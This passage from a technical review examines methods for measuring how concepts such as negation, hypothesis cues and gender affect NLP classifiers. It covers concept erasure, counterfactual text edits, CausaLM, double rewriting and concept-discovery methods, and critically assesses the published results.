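But the erasure result has another possible explanation. Only 6.7% of the overlap examples in MultiNLI are neutral according to the human labels, so a probe for overlap can improve by learning whatever distinguishes neutral examples in general. Erasing the probe's directions would then weaken entailment against neutral even if the classifier ignored overlap. Kumar and colleagues found this kind of damage on MultiNLI with negation as the concept. Jacovi and colleagues support their reading by noting that the effects match how often overlap occurs with each label, but erasing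 a contaminated probe's directions would produce the same match.

The value of 0.006 is also less informative than it looks, because the classifier may have assigned contradiction a very low probability for these examples with or without overlap.

### Cues in the hypothesis alone

For the next concept, Jacovi and colleagues trained a version of RoBERTa on hypotheses without premises. An example has the concept if this hypothesis-only classifier labels it correctly. They then erased the concept from the classifier that takes both sentences as input. In MultiNLI, the erasure had almost no effect against either foil.

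*Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) provides similar evidence. It tested ordinary inference classifiers on MultiNLI's development examples with the premises removed. RoBERTa scored 35.2%, about the same as always choosing the most common label (35.4%), while an older type of network scored 45.2%. However, a classifier that has always seen premises may respond unusually to an empty one, for instance by labeling everything neutral because an empty premise entails very little. The low score therefore doesn't rule out that RoBERTa uses cues in the hypothesis when a premise is present.

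In SNLI, the effects were 0.463 and 0.505. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that SNLI hypotheses reveal more about the label, as Gururangan and colleagues had found. But the only training sets Jacovi and colleagues list are BIOS and MultiNLI, so their classifier apparently never trained on SNLI and had no chance to learn its specific cues.

The size of these effects is also suspicious. Entailment's share cannot exceed 1, so a drop of 0.505 leaves it at 0.495 or lower on average. If the eraser had wiped out the entire representation, all logits would be equal (apart from any constant the output layer adds), every share would be 0.5, and the effect would be close to 0.5 against both foils, which roughly matches the SNLI results. Jacovi and colleagues could have tested this explanation by removing the same number of random directions, but they report no such control. The explanation fits the overlap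 result less well, since destroying the whole representation should have affected both foils.

It is also doubtful that "the hypothesis gives the label away" is one concept. It combines negation, a cue for contradiction; general nouns, a cue for entailment; and purpose clauses, a cue for neutral. An effect near zero could mean that the classifier ignores all of these cues or that the probe found no direction they share. The label counts for this concept also look wrong. The human labels for these examples are almost evenly split, with 33.9% entailment, but the classifier supposedly chose entailment for 49.1%. This difference alone would account for about four fifths of all the classifier's errors, even though these examples were selected for being easy.

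### Negation

Erasing negation from the last layer had been inconclusive, so two of the researchers rewrote hypotheses by hand, adding a negation while trying to keep the meaning. For example, "The street is crowded" became "The street is not empty". They rewrote 90 hypotheses that the classifier had labelled entailment and 90 it had labelled neutral.

This intervention adds the concept instead of removing it, so the sign has a different meaning than it does with erasure. If adding a negation to a hypothesis that the classifier originally labelled as entailment lowers entailment's share against contradiction by 0.195, contradiction's share rises by the same amount, because the two shares sum to one. The table lists contradiction as the fact, so a positive number there means that negation supports contradiction. With erasure, a positive number only means that the prediction had depended on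 the concept.

Negation shifted the classifier from entailment towards contradiction (0.195) much more than from neutral towards contradiction (0.051). This differs from what we would expect from the label counts, since sentences with negation are slightly rarer among neutral predictions than among entailment predictions. One possible reason for the difference is that the first average comes from sentences originally labelled as entailment and the second from sentences originally labelled as neutral.

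This is probably the most trustworthy of the three inference results, because the rewritten texts avoid the problem of a contaminated probe. But adding "not" while keeping the meaning usually requires an opposite, such as "empty" for "crowded". An opposite is itself a sign of contradiction, so the classifier may have reacted to "empty" instead of "not". Paraphrases of similar length without a negation would provide a baseline. The original texts came from SNLI, although Jacovi and colleagues label the result as MultiNLI.

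Later work confirms that negation words still predict contradiction. In the data that *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) analysed, every hypothesis containing "nobody is" was a contradiction. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) found that a classifier that sees only hypotheses still relies on "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" to predict contradiction. Its average confidence is higher for contradiction (0.84) than for neutral (0.62) or entailment (0.58). Training a full classifier to give less weight to examples that such cues give away raised its SNLI accuracy by only 0.20 percentage points. This is weak evidence about whether the classifier stopped using negation, because the same cues help on SNLI's test set.

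### Gender in biographies

For BIOS, Jacovi and colleagues erased gender from the last layer with INLP and compared every pair of occupations. For each occupation as the fact, they looked for the foil with the largest effect. These are the five largest:

| Fact (share of men) | Foil (share of men) | Pairwise effect | "Male" supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paralegal (9%) | Attorney (62%) | 0.804 | Attorney |
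| Professor (55%) | Teacher (41%) | 0.225 | Professor |
| Accountant (63%) | Psychologist (37%) | 0.108 | Accountant |
| Nurse (9%) | Physician (47%) | 0.084 | Physician |
| Teacher (41%) | Poet (53%) | 0.072 | Poet |

The last column comes from the cosine between the gender direction and the direction that separates the two labels. In all five pairs, "male" supports the occupation with the larger share of men in BIOS. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that the classifier uses gender to choose between occupations that are similar in content but differ in their share of women.

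Another of their measurements helps explain why similar occupations rank highest. They kept only the part of the representation that separates two labels and measured how much all the label probabilities changed. The measure was a symmetric version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For biographies labelled "paralegal", the change was 4.68 with "attorney" as the foil and 0.78 with "surgeon". Most of the evidence for "paralegal" also supports "attorney", so a modest amount of gender information can determine which of the two the classifier predicts.

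The effects also fall off quickly. The table shows each occupation's best foil, so none of the other 22 occupations has a foil with an effect above 0.072. "Attorney" is one of them, so erasing gender hardly weakens it against "paralegal", even though it strongly weakens "paralegal" against "attorney". This could be because erasing gender weakens "attorney" for male attorneys and strengthens it for female ones, and the two changes largely cancel in the average.

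### Masking names and pronouns

Jacovi and colleagues also replaced the names and pronouns in each biography with RoBERTa's mask token, which stands for a missing word. The table gives the resulting pairwise effects in percentage points, so 10.5 is 0.105 on the scale used above.

| Fact | Largest effects | Most negative effect |
|---|---|---|
| Paralegal | Attorney 10.5, accountant 1.2 | – |
| Interior designer | Architect 4.1, photographer 2.9 | – |
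| Nurse | Physician 3.5, surgeon 1.8 | – |
| Rapper | DJ 1.9, composer 1.8 | – |
| Attorney | Professor 1.3, journalist 0.5 | Paralegal −0.2 |
| Physician | Professor 0.6, surgeon 0.4 | Nurse −0.3 |

Unlike with erasure, a negative value here means the names and pronouns supported the foil. In biographies labelled "attorney", they slightly favoured "paralegal" on average (−0.2). Jacovi and colleagues don't separate these biographies by gender, but women's names probably favoured "paralegal" and men's names "attorney", which would make −0.2 the average of two larger, opposite effects.

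The ranking agrees well with the erasure results. In both experiments, "attorney" is the strongest foil for "paralegal", and "physician" for "nurse". But the effect sizes are very different. Erasing gender reduced the share of "paralegal" against "attorney" by 0.804, almost eight times as much as masking did.

### Why do erasure and masking disagree?

Part of the difference comes from the scale. Suppose a single biography starts with a share of 0.99 for "paralegal" against "attorney", which is a margin of 4.6. A 0.105 drop in share lowers the margin by 2.6, to 2.0, and a 0.804 drop lowers it by 6.1, to −1.5. The second drop is nearly eight times the first in share, but only about 2.4 times in margin. The published averages may hide a more complicated pattern, but this example suggests that the effects of the two interventions differ less than they appear to on the share scale.

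Masking also leaves other signs of gender in place, such as "husband" and "mother", so in this respect it underestimates the influence of gender. It can also overestimate that influence, because names indicate more than gender. Jacovi and colleagues mention the surname Azevedo, which is common among Portuguese speakers. A classifier could associate such a name with particular occupations.

Erasure probably errs in the other direction, because it may also remove part of the difference between paralegal and attorney work. The risk is greatest for this pair because their shares of men differ more than those of any other pair in the top five.

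The size of the paralegal result supports this suspicion. A drop of 0.804 means the average share of "paralegal" fell below 0.2. Destroying all the information would have left it near 0.5, so erasure must have pushed these biographies towards "attorney". If the classifier had lost only its knowledge of the person's gender, the descriptions of paralegal work should still have supported "paralegal". That support may be too weak to outweigh the classifier's general preference for "attorney", or the eraser may have removed the information about paralegal work too. Alternatively, setting the gender component to zero may have moved the biographies to a point more typical of men than of an average biography.

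### Did later studies find the same?

The finding about paralegals and attorneys is well supported. De-Arteaga and colleagues had already swapped gendered words in biographies and looked for people whom the classifier labelled correctly only after the swap. Among men, the most affected pair was paralegals mistaken for attorneys, followed by interior designers mistaken for architects. The classifier's only input was which words occurred in the text.

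Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024), in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, found the same two pairs with a linear classifier on top of BERT. They kept the part of the representation that carries no linear information about gender and replaced the rest with the value that a regression predicts for the other gender. Of the male paralegals whom the classifier labelled correctly after this change, it had previously labelled 33.33% as attorneys. Of the male interior designers whom it labelled correctly after the change, it had previously labelled 38.46% as architects. They recovered eight of the ten occupation pairs that De-Arteaga and colleagues had reported. Three quite different classifiers and several kinds of intervention therefore point to the paralegal and attorney pair, although all three classifiers learned from BIOS, where only 9% of paralegals are men.

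*On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (An, Baumler and colleagues, 2025) changed the first names in BIOS biographies and asked four open large language models to predict the occupation, using more than 12 million prompts. The models recognised occupations dominated by one gender more often when the name matched that gender. However, a name's position along the models' internal gender direction was only weakly related to the bias in their predictions, so measuring the representation alone would not have been a reliable way to audit that bias.

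An and colleagues also found that gender and occupation influence each other in the model's representation. The same name moved towards the female end of the gender direction when the text mentioned a nurse, and towards the male end when it mentioned a comedian. The gender direction therefore partly reflects occupation. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) cites a similar finding, that changing how a language model represents gender internally can also change the profession of the person it describes.

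Newer erasers have not solved this problem. In *MUtE*, Saillenfest (2026) removed gender from BERT's representations of BIOS until even nonlinear probes could not detect it, then trained new occupation classifiers on the result. Their accuracy was 70.2%, compared with 80.0% on the original representations and 51.2% and 55.4% after two older nonlinear erasers. The typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier correctly labelled their occupation fell from 0.164 to 0.091. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable because gender helps to predict occupations in these data. But accuracy stayed roughly the same when De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted names and pronouns, so much of the ten-point loss probably comes from removing information about the occupations themselves.

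*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) shows the same trade-off within a single method. Occupation accuracy was 70.2% with a setting that let probes detect gender 64.1% of the time. It fell to 54.2% with a setting that reduced gender detection to 54.0%, though that setting also kept fewer dimensions of the representation.

These results make the direction of the gender effect much more certain than its size. The value of 0.804 comes from one trained classifier and one eraser, with no measure of variation between training runs. The check that Kumar and colleagues recommend would show how much of that value comes from damage done by the eraser. A researcher could train an occupation classifier only on women's biographies, so that learning the difference between women and men would not help it, and then erase gender in the same way. If "paralegal" still lost most of its share against "attorney",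 the original result would reflect the eraser more than the classifier's use of gender.

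## Can a concept's effect be measured by changing the text?

Erasing gender changed the occupation classifier's output, but part of that change probably reflected damage to the rest of the representation. Editing the text avoids this problem because the analyst runs the same unmodified classifier on both versions. This also works for commercial language models whose representations outsiders cannot see. But a woman's job application has no counterpart that differs only in her gender, so someone has to write one, find a close substitute or approximate its representation.

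### Average and individual effects

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined the causal concept effect for image classifiers. For a classifier $f$ and a concept $C$ that is either present (1) or absent (0), the average effect is

$$\text{CaCE} = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(C=1)] - \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(C=0)]$$

The notation $do(C=1)$ means that somebody sets the concept to 1, which is different from selecting inputs that already have it. The individual effect of changing the concept to the value $c'$ in one text $x$ is

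$$\text{ICaCE} = \mathbb{E}[f(X') \mid x, do(C=c')] - f(x)$$

The expectation averages over the different texts that the same change could produce. In practice, the analyst often uses a single edited text $\tilde{x}$ and computes $f(\tilde{x}) - f(x)$.

Both effects are vectors with one entry per label, so subtracting one entry from another compares the effect on two labels. Suppose a classifier sorts job applications into "interview", "waiting list" and "reject". Changing an applicant from a man to a woman moves the probabilities from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), so the individual effect is (−0.2, −0.1, 0.3). Subtracting the "reject" entry from the "interview" entry gives −0.5.

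This reading is only approximate. "Interview" was twice as likely as "waiting list" before the change and still is, so the margin between them hasn't moved. The difference for this pair is nevertheless −0.1, which wrongly suggests that the change hurt "interview" more. Both labels lost the same proportion of their probability to "reject", but "interview" started with more and so lost more in absolute terms. The change in $\log(p_a/p_b)$ equals the change in the margin and needs only the output probabilities.

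### Confounders and mediators

It may seem easier to skip the editing and compare real texts that have the concept with real texts that lack it. To see why this misleads, suppose that women in a set of applications state less experience than men, perhaps because more of them took career breaks. A causal graph represents such assumptions as arrows from causes to effects:

$$\text{gender} \rightarrow \text{experience}, \qquad \text{gender} \rightarrow \text{text}, \qquad \text{experience} \rightarrow \text{text} \rightarrow \text{output}$$

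Half of the applicants are men. Long experience is stated by 80% of the men and 20% of the women. The classifier gives "interview" a probability of 0.2, then adds 0.3 if the applicant is a man and another 0.2 if the applicant states long experience.

An analyst measuring the effect of experience finds that applications with long experience have an average probability of 0.64, and those with short experience 0.26. The difference is 0.38, although changing the experience in any one application changes the probability by only 0.2. The rest comes from gender, because most applicants with long experience are men. Gender is a confounder because it influences the concept under study and also affects the text in other ways. Even if the classifier ignored experience, the two groups would still differ by 0.18.

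If the analyst studies gender instead, experience becomes a mediator, which means it transmits part of gender's effect. Changing only the words that indicate gender changes the probability by 0.3, which is the direct effect. Letting the stated experience change as well adds 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, for a total effect of 0.42. The analyst needs the direct effect to test whether the classifier penalises women's names, and the total effect to estimate how women would fare under it.

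The total effect depends on the assumed graph as well as on the classifier. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about image classifiers, arguing that readers have to interpret an explanation under the same causal assumptions that produced it. Two auditors who assume different graphs could therefore report different effects for the same classifier, even if both calculate correctly.

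Correlated concepts can also make concept directions misleading. Goyal and colleagues trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using data in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones green. The network learned not to use colour. Recolouring a bar left its prediction unchanged, so the causal concept effect of colour was zero. Yet colour got a TCAV score of 1.0. Goyal and colleagues think the correlation probably caused this score. Another possible reason is that TCAV does not measure the size of an influence.

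### Edits by people and by language models

People can write the missing texts, as Jacovi and colleagues did when they added negations by hand, but this is slow and expensive for large datasets. *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) uses a large language model to make the edits instead. The prompt specifies the concept, its new value, and the confounders to hold fixed. The analyst also tells the model to hold the mediators fixed when measuring the direct effect, or that they may change when measuring the total effect.

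In their example, a classifier suggests diseases based on a patient's message describing a bad cough, a sore throat and a lost sense of taste. In their graph, a cough can cause a sore throat, so the sore throat is a mediator. When they asked GPT-4 to weaken the cough and hold the other symptoms fixed, it changed only the sentences about the cough. They then told it that the cough could affect the throat. One of the two resulting messages described a milder sore throat, while the other left its symptoms nearly unchanged.

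Some variation is appropriate, because a milder cough doesn't always mean a milder sore throat. But the language model's edits may not reflect how often the two go together, in which case even an average over many edits gives the wrong total effect. Gat and colleagues suggest weighting the edits by how likely each outcome is. In the job application example, someone would have to supply the real relationship between gender and experience. The direct effect can be measured without that information, so it is usually safer to report.

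Newer prompts restrict the language model's edits further. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) uses questions from a test of social bias. Its prompt tells the model to edit only the clauses that state the concept and to add no new facts about the people described. This suits measuring direct effects, but it can leave indirect evidence in place, such as a women's college in an application that now describes a man.

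The result also depends on whether the edit removes a concept or replaces it. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) points out that if an edit deletes a person's race but keeps the name, a language model may still infer the race from the name. Replacing one stated race with another is less vulnerable to this problem, because the model may use the stated race instead of inferring one from the name.

Many language-model edits are instead meant to find a small change that flips the label. *Let the CAT out of the bag* (Chemmengath, Azad and colleagues, 2021) generates such edits and lists the attributes each one adds or removes. In one headline about film studios suing file traders, replacing "file" with "tax" changed the label from science and technology to business. According to the method, this edit added entertainment and politics and removed cryptography. These attributes help a reader understand the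 flip, but they don't measure a concept's effect, because the search keeps only edits that change the label and each edit may alter several attributes at once.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten language models to edit texts so that the labels the models themselves assigned would flip. The success rate was about 12 percentage points higher with each doubling in model size. When the models were told to identify the key evidence first, their edits matched human annotations better but flipped fewer labels. An edit that looks sensible to people may therefore fail to change what the classifier uses.

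### Matching with real texts

Generating an edit for every text takes time and money, and privacy rules may forbid sending the texts to an outside company. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) uses edited texts to train a second model that imitates the classifier on both the originals and the edits. Gat and colleagues object that each classifier then needs its own proxy. They propose matching instead, which uses a real text that already has the other value of the concept. For a man's application, the analyst would look for a woman's application that is as similar as possible in every other respect:

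$$m(x) = \underset{x' \,:\, C(x')=c'}{\arg\max}\ \cos(\phi(x), \phi(x'))$$

Here $\phi$ is an encoder that turns each text into a vector. The estimated effect is $f(m(x)) - f(x)$, or the average of this difference over the $K$ most similar texts.

An ordinary encoder may treat two applications as similar when both are about accounting, even if they state very different experience. Gat and colleagues therefore train an encoder for each concept. It learns to place a text close to language-model edits that change the right concept, and close to real texts that have the new value and agree on the confounders. It also learns to keep the text away from edits that change the wrong concept and from real texts that disagree on the confounders. A language model is needed only for this training, and matching afterwards is up to 1,000 times faster than generating edits.

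### How well did edits and matches work?

Gat and colleagues tested both approaches on restaurant reviews from CEBaB, a benchmark in which people had edited reviews one concept at a time. The concepts were food, service, ambiance and noise. Each had three possible values, which allows six changes per concept, or 24 in total. They explained five classifiers that predicted a review's star rating: DistilBERT, BERT and RoBERTa, which they had fine-tuned for the task, and two Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which they only prompted.

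They compared each estimated effect vector with the one from the human edit. Each error below is the average of three measures of distance between these vectors, taken over all classifiers and concept changes, so lower is better.

| Method | One edit or match | Ten edits or matches |
|---|---|---|
| T5, fine-tuned on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT with three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
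| Matching with the trained encoder | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Random text with the same other concepts | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Matching with an ordinary sentence encoder | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Random text with the new concept value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Generated edits were clearly more accurate than matches. The small T5 model did best, although it may have had an advantage because it was trained on edits written for the same benchmark. Averaging helped every method. Averaging ten random texts (0.54) did almost as well as using the single best match from the trained encoder (0.52), so simple averaging can achieve much of what careful matching does.

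The pool of candidates probably limits matching. It held only about 730 reviews, and few of them can have agreed with a given review on everything but one concept. When Gat and colleagues added the human edits to the pool, the trained encoder's error fell to 0.09. An auditor can't count on finding such close matches, but a company with millions of old applications would have a much better pool than this experiment.

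Gat and colleagues repeated the test on tweets, with the writer's age, gender and job as concepts and the tweet's stance on a subject as the label. The matches had to come from tweets about other subjects. The ranking was the same as before, both with a single edit or match and with ten. The overall errors were 0.39 for ChatGPT's edits, 0.59 for the trained encoder and 0.66 for random texts. But GPT-4 had written the reference edits, as they acknowledge, and this may have favoured ChatGPT's edits.

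### Training a representation without the concept

*CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2020), developed before language models could edit text reliably, aims to measure a concept's effect without editing the text. Its example is a sentiment classifier for political news. Replacing the politician in an article would also change the article's topics and adjectives, so changing only the politician is nearly impossible. *CausaLM* instead trains a second version of BERT whose representation lacks the concept.

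They continue BERT's original training and add two classifiers on top of it. One predicts the concept to forget, and the other predicts a control concept, a likely confounder that the representation should keep. The loss is

$$L = L_{\text{BERT}} + L_{\text{control}} - \lambda L_{\text{concept}}$$

Because of the minus sign, BERT is trained to increase the concept classifier's error, while the concept classifier is trained to reduce it. The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly this error affects BERT's training. Feder and colleagues then train one task classifier on the original BERT and another on the altered version. For each test text, they add up the absolute differences between the two classifiers' label probabilities, then average these sums across the texts.

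They checked the estimates on 33,738 template sentences, each labelled with a mood, and measured the true effects of gender and race by swapping names and pronouns. They also varied how strongly these concepts correlated with mood, and compared their method with INLP, which erases a concept by removing one linear direction after another.

| Concept | Correlation with mood | True effect | CausaLM | INLP |
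|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | None | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Gender | Weak | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.331 |
| Gender | Strong | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.437 |
| Race | None | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.591 |
| Race | Weak | 0.027 | 0.040 | 0.621 |
| Race | Strong | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.650 |

CausaLM estimated effects much more accurately than INLP, possibly because INLP does nothing to preserve the control concept. CausaLM estimated the effect of adjectives on the sentiment of reviews at 0.385. The true effect, measured by deleting the adjectives, was 0.397. Comparing reviews with and without the concept gave an estimate of only 0.01.

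The results for small effects are less convincing. With no correlation, CausaLM's estimate for race was more than three times the true value. Two separately trained classifiers will disagree somewhat for reasons unrelated to the concept, and these disagreements can't cancel out when the differences are absolute. The true values also come from swapping one gender or race for another, whereas CausaLM removes the concept, which would often have a smaller effect. The close agreement in some rows may therefore be partly luck.

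Adding up absolute values also discards the sign for each label, so a total of 0.125 doesn't show which moods gender supports. The two classifiers' probabilities would still allow one label to be compared with another, but the comparison would describe the difference between two classifiers, and the second may have learned to rely on other features once the concept was gone.

### Correcting for unwanted changes

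Gat and colleagues proved that approximate counterfactual texts always rank concept changes in the order of their true effects if the errors in the texts average out, while methods that use only observed data cannot guarantee this order. But the errors often don't average out. For example, a language model that edits the sentiment of a review tends to correct the spelling as well.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, correct for this by rewriting twice. If a text has the concept, a language model first removes it and then puts it back. The analyst compares the two rewritten texts and leaves the original out. With $s$ as the score and $\text{Re}(x, c)$ as the rewrite of $x$ with concept value $c$, the effect for such a text is

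$$\delta = s(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(x,0),1)) - s(\text{Re}(x,0))$$

For a text without the concept, the two rewrites go in the opposite order:

$$\delta = s(\text{Re}(x,1)) - s(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(x,1),0))$$

Both texts in each comparison now have correct spelling, so its influence cancels.

Reber and colleagues developed the method for reward models, which score how good a language model's responses are. In one test, they added typing errors only to film reviews that started with a vowel, then measured the effect of starting with a vowel, which should be about zero. One such review scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also corrected the errors, and the score rose to −5.6. Judging by this rewrite alone, starting with a vowel would seem to lower the score by two points. Rewriting the review again to start with a vowel left the score at −5.6, so the effect measured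 between the two rewrites was zero. Across the dataset, the single-rewrite estimate became more biased as the number of errors grew, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

They also tested a DistilBERT sentiment classifier, which shouldn't respond much to a review's length. They selected sets of 9,374 reviews with increasingly strong correlations between length and positive sentiment. The plain difference between long and short reviews followed this correlation closely. Single rewrites gave effects near zero that became slightly more negative as the correlation grew, while double rewrites stayed near zero. For an analyst with a similar classifier, a single rewrite may be good enough when the editor makes few other changes. Checking with a double rewrite is inexpensive, since rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

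The correction assumes that the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score simply adds to that of everything else. The first assumption could easily fail for gender. If the editor mentions children when it turns a man into a woman and sport when it turns a woman into a man, the two rewritten texts differ in more than gender and the error remains. The second assumption tends to fail when $s$ is a probability, because the same change has less effect when the probability is already close to 0 or 1. Using the margin between two labels as $s$ would reduce this problem and show which of the two labels the concept favours.

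### Comparing the edit with a paraphrase

Prompted language models often change their answers after edits that shouldn't matter. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical questions. Its answer changed in 14.9% of cases when they swapped the patient's gender, and in 14.1% when they only paraphrased one sentence of the question. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% rate alone is not strong evidence that the model uses gender.

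One recommended test is to compare every concept edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text's tokens. An earlier study had found that language models were sensitive to patients' gender and to writing style when recommending treatment. When this test was applied to that study, only 5 of 120 comparisons were significant. At an uncorrected 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about six.

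Gender can still have an effect when gender swaps and paraphrases change answers equally often. The swaps might push answers consistently towards one diagnosis, while paraphrases push them in all directions. The rate of changed answers also misses changes that leave the top answer in place, such as a fall in its probability from 0.95 to 0.85. Yang and colleagues therefore also compare the full probabilities and use a regression to estimate the direction of the effect. The causal concept effect has a similar advantage if the analyst keeps its signs, because random reactions to wording largely cancel in the average. With their more sensitive measures, Yang and colleagues did find a clear gender bias in occupation prediction on the Bias in Bios biographies.

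## Can the concepts be discovered instead of chosen in advance?

An analyst has to name a concept before erasing it or editing it in a text, so the analysis can miss an influence that nobody thought of. Le Bail and colleagues give an example from AG News, a set of news articles labelled World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech. Their fine-tuned Pythia-1B gave the label World to a report that Lithuania had beaten the United States at Olympic basketball. The report contained "(AFP) AFP", a tag for the news agency Agence France-Presse that few analysts would have listed as a concept to test. Two concepts associated with Sports were active in the model's representation, but the tag strongly activated a concept associated with World, probably because the tag is common in world news.

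### The common recipe

Fel and colleagues show that most discovery methods solve a version of the same problem, called dictionary learning. Like contrastive concept importance, these methods approximate each text's representation as a sum of $m$ directions $v_i$, the discovered concepts, multiplied by their strengths $s_i$ in the text. The methods differ in their constraints. K-means clustering allows one concept per text, principal component analysis (PCA) requires directions at right angles, non-negative matrix factorisation forbids negative numbers, and a sparse autoencoder keeps most strengths at zero. The analyst then scores each direction's effect on the label and names the direction based on the texts that activate it most.

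The constraint affects which concepts are found. PCA reconstructs the representations most accurately, but it finds directions along which they vary, so it can miss a concept that all the texts share. Fel and colleagues also extracted concepts from image networks repeatedly, using different subsets of the data. On their measure of instability, PCA scored 0.38 to 0.43, matrix factorisation 0.14 to 0.17 and k-means 0.04 to 0.08.

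### ConceptSHAP: do the concepts contain enough information?

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, ask whether a set of concepts is sufficient for the classifier's task. They keep only the concept strengths, train a small network to turn these back into a representation, and run the rest of the classifier on the result. The completeness score compares the accuracy this achieves with the accuracy of the original classifier, after subtracting that of random guessing from both:

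$$\eta = \frac{A_{\text{concepts}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{model}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

If guessing is 50% accurate, the classifier is 90% accurate and predictions from the concepts are 86% accurate, completeness is (0.86 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.9. Yeh and colleagues learn the directions by maximising accuracy, with extra terms that keep each direction close to real pieces of text and away from the other directions.

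They then divide the completeness among the concepts with Shapley values, a method from game theory. A concept's score, which they call ConceptSHAP, is its average contribution when added to each possible subset $S$ of the other concepts:

$$\text{score}_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\big[\eta(S \cup \{i\}) - \eta(S)\big]$$

Suppose a label depends on whether exactly one of two concepts is present, so the concepts are useless separately but complete together. Each gets a score of 0.5. Two duplicate concepts that are each complete alone also get 0.5 each, even though removing one duplicate changes nothing and removing one of the interdependent concepts reduces accuracy to chance.

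Yeh and colleagues found four concepts for a network that classifies IMDB film reviews, with a completeness of 0.97. As a further test, they added five typical snippets of each concept to every test review. Before the additions, the average predicted score was 0.516, where higher means more positive.

| Frequent words | ConceptSHAP | Average prediction after adding snippets |
|---|---|---|
| Worst, awful, waste | 0.280 | 0.103 |
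| Not, too, never | 0.306 | 0.364 |
| Like, love, character | 0.174 | 0.594 |
| Excellent, wonderful, perfect | 0.141 | 0.678 |

All four ConceptSHAP scores are positive, although two of the concepts push reviews towards "negative". The scores also rank the concepts differently from the snippet test. "Not, too, never" has the highest ConceptSHAP score, but its snippets lowered the prediction much less than those with "worst" and "awful". Yeh and colleagues suggest that this concept may help detect mildly negative reviews that the "worst" and "awful" concept misses.

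*An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) shows why completeness doesn't indicate whether a concept supports or opposes a label in the simplest case, with one binary concept and two labels. The part of the score that depends on the concept then reduces to a sum of absolute values. A classifier that labels 80% of texts with the concept and 20% of texts without it "positive" therefore gets the same score as one with these percentages reversed.

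Completeness also doesn't show that the classifier uses a concept. Probes have the same problem, though it is less obvious here. If gender correlates with occupation, the small network can learn to turn "woman" into a representation typical of nurses, and the classifier will often predict the right label from it.

### COCKATIEL: how much does the output vary?

After factorising the representations of texts with the same predicted label, COCKATIEL, the method of Jourdan and colleagues, multiplies each concept's strength by a random number $M_i$ and records the classifier's output $Y$. The total Sobol index is the share of the output's variance that involves concept $i$, including its interactions with other concepts:

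$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\text{Var}(Y)}$$

Here $M_{\sim i}$ stands for the random numbers of all the other concepts. Suppose $Y$ is a logit, a linear layer follows the concepts, and the random numbers are independent with equal variance. For a single text, concept $i$ contributes $c_i = s_i (w \cdot v_i)$ to the logit, and the index becomes

$$S_i = \frac{c_i^2}{\sum_j c_j^2}$$

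Contributions of 2 and −1 get indices of 0.8 and 0.2, and so do contributions of −2 and 1, because squaring removes the sign. The signed contribution $c_i$ was available.

The ranking reflects something about the classifier. Jourdan and colleagues removed concepts from a RoBERTa classifier of film reviews, and its output fell faster when they started with the concepts that had the highest indices than when they removed concepts in random order.

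### HI-Concept: training for impact

Zhao, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, object that earlier discovery methods can select features that merely correlate with the output. They define a concept's impact as the change in the output when its strength is set to zero. Their method, HI-Concept, extends ConceptSHAP's training with a term that keeps the reconstruction close to the original representation and another that rewards impact:

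$$L_{\text{causal}} = -\sum_{x} \sum_{i} \big| f(\hat{h}(x) \setminus i) - f(\hat{h}(x)) \big|$$

Here, $\hat{h}(x)$ is the reconstruction, $\hat{h}(x) \setminus i$ is the reconstruction without concept $i$, and $f$ is the rest of the classifier. Zhao and colleagues add the impact term halfway through training and adjust only the concept directions from then on, so that the network keeps its ability to reconstruct.

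For a BERT classifier of AG News, removing one concept found by HI-Concept reduced agreement with the original predictions by 10.5 percentage points on average, compared with 4.4 points for ConceptSHAP and 3.0 for HI-Concept without its impact term. The term clearly does what Zhao and colleagues designed it to do, but a larger impact is less surprising when the method is trained to produce it. A direction may have a large impact because setting its strength to zero creates a representation that no real text would have, and training for impact could favour such directions.

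### ClassifSAE: a sparse autoencoder with a small classifier

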